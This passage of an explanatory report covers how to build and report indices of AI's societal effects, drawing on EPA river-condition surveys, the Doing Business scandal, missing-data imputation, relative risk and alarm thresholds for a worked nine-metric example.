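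One example in the guidelines is an index of bottom-dwelling animals in estuaries along the Gulf of Mexico. Its developers classed sites as degraded or undegraded from oxygen levels, contaminants in the sediment and the sediment's toxicity to test organisms, without looking at the animals living there. They then used a statistical method to find the combination of animal measurements that best separated the two groups. This combination included species diversity and the shares of certain worms, clams and small crustaceans. The combined index classified sites correctly more often than any of its parts. This is good evidence that it detects pollution and low oxygen, but the developers didn't set out to test its response to other damage, such as altered river flow.

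Researchers also need to hold back some sites while they build the index, because a formula can fit chance patterns in the data it came from. If it correctly classifies 90% of the sites used to build it but only 65% of the sites held back, 65% is the better guide to how it will perform elsewhere. The held-back sites have to include damaged ones, but EPA's included none when it checked its national fish index.

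Repeat visits then show how much of a change in the index is noise. Jackson and colleagues recommend separately measuring differences between field crews, within a season and between years. They would estimate the differences between years at sites known to have stayed in the same condition. Suppose the three kinds of difference have standard deviations of 3, 4 and 5 points. The standard deviation for a single visit is then √(3² + 4² + 5²), or about 7.1 points. Averaging visits by three different crews on three dates in the same summer would reduce this only to about 5.8, because all three visits would share the effects of that year's weather. An agency that wants to measure a trend therefore needs several years of data, however carefully it samples in any one year.

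### An independent check for AI

Researchers can check some AI indices against existing data. Shin tested an index of national capacity, which combines population, human capital and AI preparedness, against countries' total economic output in 2024. Shin predicted each country's output from data on the others. Adding AI preparedness to population and human capital reduced the typical prediction error by 11%. The results were stable under 27 alternative rules for building the index.

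Output is a reasonable check on a measure of productive capacity, though Shin does not claim to have measured AI's effect on productivity. Output would be a poor check on an index of AI's social effects, because it depends on many things besides AI and could rise while benefits offices wrongly refused more claims.

The closest equivalent to independently measured pollution is probably data on how much people use AI. Designers could choose their metrics using usage data from half of a country's regions, then test whether the index changes more in the high-use regions of the other half. They couldn't use the same data for both steps. Even a strong relationship in the second half might have another cause, as with the American states where people use Claude most.

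Another test is to calculate the index for years before generative AI was in wide use. Any large movement in those years, such as the rise in young Americans' relative employment in exposed occupations early in the pandemic, must have another cause. Swings of that size in this metric can therefore occur without generative AI, and anyone interpreting an index that included it would need to allow for them.

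Some metrics allow a more direct check, such as an audit of benefit claims or a comparison of payroll records with a household survey. These checks would show whether a metric is accurate, but not how much of a change AI had caused.

### When missing data look like success

A gap in the data can make conditions seem to improve. Suppose an agency is responsible for 1,000 rivers. In its first survey it finds 400 in good condition and 500 failing, and it has no data on the other 100. It then loses part of its budget and stops sampling 200 of the failing rivers. No river changes. The reported share in good condition depends on how the agency treats the rivers it didn't sample:

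| Treatment of unsampled rivers | First survey | Second survey |
|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 44% | 57% |
| Assume they match the average of sampled rivers | 44% | 57% |
| Use each river's last known result, if any | 44% | 44% |
| Count them as failing | 40% | 40% |
| Report the possible range | 40–50% | 40–70% |

The first two methods produce an apparent recovery. A headline count of failing rivers would do the same, falling from 500 to 300. Using the last known result works here because nothing changed, but over time it would hide both damage and recovery. Counting unknown rivers as failures gives the agency a reason to sample them, though it is unfair to places that can't afford monitoring. Reporting a range is the most honest method, and the range widens as the agency knows less.

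The OECD says that dropping incomplete cases gives unbiased results only if the dropped cases are a random sample of all cases. Imputation, or filling gaps with estimates, also usually assumes that data aren't missing because of their own values, and no statistical test can confirm this. The assumption fails if a government stops publishing its error rate because the rate is embarrassing. Filling that gap with its neighbours' average would then give the government a better score than its true rate would.

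When gaps in the data are few and have an innocent cause, imputation is often the best remedy. Researchers should fill each gap several times with different plausible values, a method called multiple imputation, so that the results reflect the uncertainty. Filling each gap only once makes the data look more complete than they are.

The Global Index on Responsible AI fills gaps in its 15 background metrics mainly with averages for countries in the same region and income group. Average coverage is 96.4%, but the gaps are concentrated in a few places. Palestine lacks eight of the 15 metrics and Kosovo lacks seven. When auditors removed the estimates, most countries' ranks changed little, but Palestine and Antigua and Barbuda each moved by at least ten places. The auditors couldn't rule out that these two ranks reflected the imputation method rather than actual policies.

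Adeleke and colleagues point out that leaving a gap unfilled is also a kind of imputation. Averaging only the metrics that a country has is equivalent to filling in the missing one with that average. For a country missing half of its background data, reporting "not enough data to rank" would be better than using either method.

Missing evidence also has opposite effects in different parts of this index. A country gets no points for a policy that researchers don't find, so poor documentation of policies lowers its score. But the index penalizes only documented cases of harmful government uses of AI, so poor documentation of those uses raises the score. Where journalists and civil society can't investigate freely, the index could record "unknown" instead of treating the absence of reports as a clean record.

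### Pressure on the compilers

Sometimes the data are complete but somebody has changed them. The World Bank's *Doing Business* report ranked 190 economies by how easy their regulations made it to run a business. Governments set targets for their ranks. In 2012, for example, Russia's president set the goal of reaching 20th place by 2018.

The World Bank ended its Doing Business report in September 2021, after reviews found irregularities in the data for the 2018 and 2020 editions. China ranked 78th in the 2018 edition but would have ranked 85th on the corrected data. A law firm hired by the Bank concluded that staff had changed China's data under pressure from the Bank's leaders. The Bank's chief executive at the time disputed the findings about her role.

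A sensitivity analysis would not have caught this seven-place shift, because it assumes the data are correct and because ordinary changes to an index's weights move many countries further than that. Outsiders need to be able to trace a score back to its evidence.

Researchers for the Global Index on Responsible AI archive their evidence, several layers of reviewers check it, and a log records every revision. The team publishes the survey data and the scoring script, so anyone can recalculate the ranks to check the arithmetic. Outside researchers could also check the judgements by scoring a random sample of the evidence again without seeing the original scores.

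Governments can also use the published rules to find the easiest way to gain points. Because this index counts government initiatives without measuring their results, a minister could raise the score by launching a small programme that helps hardly anyone. Secret rules would be worse, because nobody could check them. Designers can reduce the incentive to launch such programmes by relying more on outcome measures that are hard to fake, such as an independent audit of refused claims.

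### AI companies as suppliers of data

AI companies have the most detailed records of how people use their products, but they also have a commercial interest in the results of an index of AI's effects. If the index suggested that their products were replacing young workers, legislators might restrict the products or customers might object.

Some companies publish part of this information voluntarily. The Anthropic Economic Index, for example, has contributed to research, including the Stanford study of young workers.

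Outsiders can check calculations that start from a company's published tables and compare the totals with surveys of workers. They generally can't read the private conversations behind the tables, so they can't check whether the company sampled and classified those conversations correctly. The company's users may also differ from other companies' users.

A change in a company's mix of products can look like a change in society. Suppose 80% of an AI company's conversations take place in a chatbot, where people hand over the whole task 30% of the time. The other 20% take place in a coding tool, where they do so 80% of the time. The overall share is 0.8 × 30% + 0.2 × 80%, or 40%. If the coding tool grows to 40% of conversations, the overall share rises to 50%, even though people use each product as before. That growth may matter for programmers' jobs, but it would not show that office workers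 in general were handing over more of their work. An index would need separate figures for each product.

Voluntary disclosure can also decline. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), transparency about foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind most AI products, fell in 2025 after improving the year before. Stanford HAI adds that developers of the most advanced models rarely report results on tests of responsible AI, and that no standardised data exist for tracking fairness, privacy and explainability over time. If a company stops reporting, an index's operators should show the gap instead of carrying forward the last favourable figure.

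River regulators also depend on data from the businesses they regulate. American factories with discharge permits typically measure their own waste and report the results. But a biologist can sample the fish downstream without the factory's permission. Researchers could similarly measure AI's effects using payroll records, household surveys and audits of public offices, which don't require an AI company's help. An index should base its score on such sources and use company data mainly to investigate causes.

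Outside researchers could get secure access to a random sample of conversations, with personal details removed, and classify them again. They would have to trust the company to draw the sample fairly, unless an auditor could inspect the system that selects it. Companies could also commit to announcing changes of method in advance and publishing results under both the old and new methods for a few months. Researchers could then tell whether a sudden jump came from the users or from the method.

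## Reporting a headline without losing the failures

Governments could track AI's effects with a single score, a dashboard of separate metrics, or both. Economists have long argued over the same choice for measures to complement gross domestic product (GDP), the standard measure of economic output.

### Whether to publish one number

A 2009 commission led by the economists Joseph Stiglitz, Amartya Sen and Jean-Paul Fitoussi wanted governments to report people's present well-being separately from whether it could last. It compared a single number for both to a meter that combined a car's speed with the fuel left in its tank. Such a meter would not help the driver, who needs to know both values.

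Ravallion (2011), in *Mashup Indices of Development*, raised a broader objection to what he calls mashup indices, whose designers choose the metrics and weights with little guidance from theory. GDP also adds unlike things together, but market prices supply its weights. A composite index of AI's effects would be a mashup, since a wrongly refused benefit claim has no market price.

Ravallion argues that people who act on an index need its components. Suppose one district scores 20 for income and 80 for public services, and another scores 80 for income and 20 for public services. Both average 50, so a government that allocated help by the average would treat them alike, even though the first needs income support and the second needs better public services.

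Small differences in a total can also have large consequences. The World Bank's fund for poor countries allocates aid using an index of their policies and institutions that puts extra weight on governance. That index has a correlation of 0.96 with an equally weighted version, but aid per person rises roughly with the fifth power of the score, so a country that scores 5% higher gets about 28% more per person. Ravallion estimated that the extra weight on governance raised aid by at least 20% for 16 of 77 countries and cut it by at least 20% for 15 others.

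Defenders of headline scores reply that few people read dashboards. *Counting What Counts* (2026), by the UN High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP, proposes a dashboard of 31 indicators but also recommends developing a few headline measures to focus attention, guide public debate and strengthen accountability. When some indicators improve and others get worse, readers can't tell from a dashboard whether a country is better off overall. The group also calls it "myopic" to judge AI's merit to society by its contribution to GDP alone, but people will probably keep doing so if no other number is as easy to quote.

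The evidence that headline scores improve policy is mostly anecdotal. The World Bank's *Doing Business* team argued that a single ranking "creates pressure to reform". But in a case Ravallion recounts, the pressure was to raise the score. A cabinet minister under orders to improve a country's rank did so with a few simple legal changes, which the minister readily admitted were unlikely to have much effect on the country's development.

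The UN group could not agree on a headline measure. It offered two illustrations. One adjusts household income for inequality, and the other also reduces the result when a country falls short of a benchmark in an area such as health. Samans, Ben Rouin and colleagues (2026), in *Progressing Beyond GDP*, proposed a headline measure called Gross National Sustainable Development. More than 160 governments, organisations and others then submitted views. According to the United Nations (2026), some wanted no headline number, some a few and some a single composite index. Consultations resumed in November and are meant to lead to negotiations on a General Assembly resolution.

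The Global Pulse, an AI measure, has no combined score. Jackson argues that no single statistic can show whether AI is making things better or worse.

Ravallion's objections are decisive against using a total to allocate money or choose policies, but weaker against publishing one to draw readers to the details. He does not want to abandon composite indices, but asks for clearer warnings and suggests websites where readers can set their own weights, as they can on the OECD's Better Life Index. Letting readers choose the weights makes the value judgements visible, but a minister could always find weights that give a good result. An official headline with fixed weights is better for accountability, as long as the failures appear beside it.

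### How the US rivers survey reports

EPA's *National Rivers and Streams Assessment* gives no overall score for the country's rivers. It combines metrics into one index for invertebrates and another for fish, then reports the share of river length in each condition. For invertebrates, 28% of the length was good, 25% fair and 47% poor. For fish, 35% was good, 19% fair and 29% poor, and EPA had no assessment for the other 16%. (The fish figures add up to 99% because of rounding.)

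The estimates come from 1,851 sites, each representing a known number of miles. The national percentages have a margin of error of about five points. EPA's *National Rivers and Streams Assessment 2018-19* (2022), an interactive dashboard, marks statistically significant changes since earlier surveys and lets readers look up particular regions.

Some regional changes don't appear in the national figures. The share of river length with good invertebrate communities did not change significantly nationally between 2013–14 and 2018–19, but it fell by 13 percentage points in the Northern Plains and rose by 12 in the Western Mountains.

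Reporting unassessed rivers separately also matters. When crews tested small samples of fish flesh for mercury, the fish exceeded the limit in 5% of river length and met it in 21%. The other 74% had no result, mainly because the crews caught no fish big enough to sample. If EPA had left out the unassessed rivers, it would have reported that fish exceeded the limit in 19% of river length. Many readers would take that figure to describe all rivers, when it would cover only those with a result.

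A report without a headline number leaves editors to choose one. MPR News ran an Associated Press story on the survey under the headline *Latest EPA assessment shows almost no improvement in river and stream nitrogen* (2024). The headline was accurate, but the survey also found that the share of river length in poor condition for phosphorus had fallen by almost 18 percentage points, and that the share with good fish communities had risen by over 10. A headline about phosphorus or fish would have given a much more positive impression.

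### Relative risk

EPA reports two figures for each stressor beside the biological results. As Van Sickle (2005), in *Relative Risk*, explained to a workshop, extent shows how widespread a problem is, and relative risk shows how severe its effects are where it occurs. More exactly, relative risk is

relative risk = share with poor biology where the stressor is poor ÷ share with poor biology elsewhere

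The table below divides 1,000 miles of river so that they match EPA's national figures for nitrogen and invertebrates.

| | Poor invertebrates | Fair or good invertebrates | Total miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor for nitrogen | 254 | 186 | 440 |
| Fair or good for nitrogen | 216 | 344 | 560 |
| Total | 470 | 530 | 1,000 |

Invertebrates are in poor condition in 254 of the 440 miles with too much nitrogen (57.7%) and in 216 of the other 560 miles (38.6%). Dividing the first percentage by the second gives a relative risk of 1.5. A relative risk of 1 would mean that poor condition was equally common in both groups.

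A third figure, attributable risk, combines extent and relative risk. If the 440 miles with too much nitrogen had the same rate of poor invertebrates as the rest, 170 of them would be poor instead of 254. The total would fall from 470 to 386, a reduction of 18%. In general,

attributable risk = E(R − 1) ÷ (1 + E(R − 1))

where E is the stressor's extent and R is its relative risk. The last column of this table applies the formula to EPA's rounded figures:

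| Stressor | River length in poor condition | Relative risk | Attributable risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nitrogen | 44% | 1.5 | 18% |
| Phosphorus | 42% | 1.7 | 23% |
| Acidification | About 1% at most | 2.1 | About 1% at most |

Acidification has the highest relative risk but affects so few rivers that fixing it would hardly change the national result. EPA estimates that fixing nutrient pollution would lift about 20% of the rivers now in poor condition out of that category, which would lower the poor share from 47% of all rivers to about 38%.

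The calculation assumes that the stressor causes the damage, that removing it would reverse the damage, and that stressors act independently. The last assumption is doubtful for nitrogen and phosphorus, since both come from fertiliser and sewage, so adding their attributable risks would be a mistake. EPA describes the figure as a way to rank stressors, not as a prediction of how much rivers would improve.

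Analysts could calculate a relative risk for AI by comparing regions. If youth hiring were poor in 12 of 20 regions with heavy AI use and in 9 of 30 others, the relative risk would be 60% ÷ 30%, or 2. But the two groups of regions might differ in ways other than AI use, as with the American states where people use Claude most.

### An invented example with nine metrics

Suppose a country tracks nine metrics, three each for work, information and institutions. Each is scored from 0 to 100, where higher is better. In the first year, all nine score 65. A year later, eight score 70 and one scores 25.

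The arithmetic mean is (8 × 70 + 25) ÷ 9, which is still 65. The geometric mean, which gives low scores more influence, falls to 62.4, and the minimum falls to 25. Reporting a mean for each area helps only a little, because work and information each score 70 and institutions score 55, which looks like a mild weakness.

The metric that fell measures wrongly refused benefit claims. Each year, inspectors re-decide a random sample of 1,000 refused claims. The metric scores 100 if no refusals were wrong and 0 if 20% or more were. Wrong refusals rose from 7% to 15%, so the score fell from 65 to 25.

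If each score has a sampling margin of about ten points and the errors are independent, the margin for the mean is only about three points. The headline is therefore quite precise, but the average it reports hides the problem. Even the drop in the geometric mean is small enough for a reader to dismiss as noise.

The choice of method also determines whether the country seems to have improved. Every version of the index gives 65 in the first year because all the scores are equal. In the second year, the index rises to about 66 if work gets half the weight, but falls to 62.5 if institutions do. We can't say whether the country is better off overall until somebody decides how much a wrongly refused claim matters compared with a young person's job.

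### The report page

A one-page report for this country could start with two lines of equal size:

- Overall score: 65, plus or minus 3 for sampling error (65 last year). Other reasonable methods give 62 to 66.
- Alarms: one of nine metrics is below its floor and has fallen sharply.

All nine scores would follow, with a floor for each and the group that scores lowest on it:

| Metric | Last year | This year | Floor | Lowest-scoring group |
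|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Work** | | | | |
| Hiring of people aged 22 to 25 in exposed jobs | 65 | 70 | 50 | People without a degree: 61 |
| Share of people aged 22 to 25 in work | 65 | 70 | 50 | Rural areas: 63 |
| Jobs cut because of AI | 65 | 70 | 40 | Office support staff: 55 |
| **Information** | | | | |
| Accuracy of AI answers about news | 65 | 70 | 50 | Minority languages: 52 |
| Search visits to publishers | 65 | 70 | 40 | Not known |
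| Telling true headlines from false | 65 | 70 | 45 | People over 70: 58 |
| **Institutions** | | | | |
| Wrongly refused benefit claims | 65 | **25 (alarm)** | 50 | People with irregular earnings: 0 |
| Planted errors that officials catch | 65 | 70 | 50 | Temporary staff: 60 |
| Services that staff can run without AI | 65 | 70 | 40 | Not known |

The last column helps locate the failure. Of the 1,000 refused claims in the sample, 200 came from people with irregular earnings, and 94 of those refusals (47%) were wrong. Of the other 800 refusals, 56 (7%) were wrong, the same as the overall rate a year earlier. A manager would first check how the software handles income that changes from month to month.

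Group figures are less precise because the samples are smaller. The margin of error is about 2 percentage points for the overall 15% but about 7 for the 47%. Figures for very small groups can also expose individuals, so the report would have to leave some of these figures out.

Unknown values need their own label, as unsampled rivers do. If the benefits office had cancelled the audit, the mean of the remaining eight metrics would have been 70, an apparent improvement of five points. Because the missing metric could be anywhere between 0 and 100, the report should instead give a range of 62 to 73. A range that wide makes a poor headline, which gives the government a reason to restore the audit.

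Each metric also needs a date. The UN group found that several indicators on its dashboard are published two to four years late, and EPA published the results of its 2018–19 survey in 2023. An AI report would probably draw on monthly payroll data and yearly audits, so its headline would combine figures from different periods. Without dates, a reader might assume that an old figure reflects AI systems released after the data were collected.

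All this makes the page harder to read than a single number. Most people will read only the top two lines, so the alarm has to be there. A newspaper could still quote the 65 and drop the alarm. The publisher could make that less likely by putting both in the same sentence of its press release and by never publishing a chart that shows only the overall score.

### How sensitive the alarms should be

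An alarm set at a metric's floor would catch values that are too low, however slowly the metric got there. Adding an alarm for sharp falls could catch trouble before the metric reaches its floor.

A sensitive alarm will sometimes go off when nothing has changed. If each score has a margin of error of ten points, the difference between two years has a margin of about 14. These are the consequences of three possible thresholds for a sharp fall, assuming independent, normally distributed errors:

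| Fall that triggers the alarm | Chance of at least one false alarm a year among nine stable metrics | Chance of detecting a real fall of 20 points |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 54% | 92% |
| 15 points | 16% | 76% |
| 20 points | 2% | 50% |

A 15-point threshold seems a reasonable compromise for this invented country. It would produce a false alarm about once every six years, and the 40-point fall in the example would almost certainly trigger it.

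The same rule would not work for group breakdowns. Dividing each metric into five equal groups would produce 45 series with margins more than twice as wide. Even with a threshold of 20 points, at least one group would trigger a false alarm in about 99% of years, and people would soon ignore the alarms. Analysts could instead choose a few groups in advance, take larger samples of them, or combine several years of data.

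Floors have a similar problem when a metric's true score is close to the floor. A metric with a true score of 52 and a floor of 50 would fall below the floor by chance in about a third of years. The report could label a score "possibly below the floor" when the shortfall is within the margin of error, and give the full warning only when it is larger.

The harm a false alarm does depends on how people respond to it. EPA's condition classes have no legal effect, so a river that EPA rates poor does not automatically breach a state's standards. An alarm in an AI report should likewise start an investigation rather than impose a penalty. Investigators would check the data first, then look for causes, including ones unrelated to AI. The alarm can then be sensitive, because a false one would waste a few weeks of work without penalizing anyone.

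### Who should set the floors

Setting a floor requires a political judgement about how many wrongly refused claims a country will tolerate and a statistical one about how large a sample is needed to detect them. In the UN talks, governments similarly give political direction and national statistical offices do the technical work.

Elected legislators should set the floors for AI's effects, after hearing from people whom a failure would harm, such as benefit claimants and young job seekers. They should state each floor in ordinary units, such as "no more than one refusal in ten may be wrong", rather than as a score, such as 50 points. Claimants can argue about a floor stated in ordinary units, and it keeps its meaning if statisticians later change the scoring scale.

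An independent statistical office should then choose the samples, margins of error and alarm thresholds, and publish the results without a minister's approval. Ministries and AI companies can give evidence, but they should not set the limits they are judged against. A government with a majority could still choose very low floors. If it must publish them before the first results, voters and opposition parties can at least object while nobody knows who would fail.

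The floors also need fixed review dates. Ravallion notes that the Human Development Index gave its three components equal weight in 1990 as an arbitrary starting point, and that twenty years of public debate had not changed the weights. A review every five years would let legislators raise a floor as services improve. If they lower one, the report should show for several years which metrics would have failed under the old floor.
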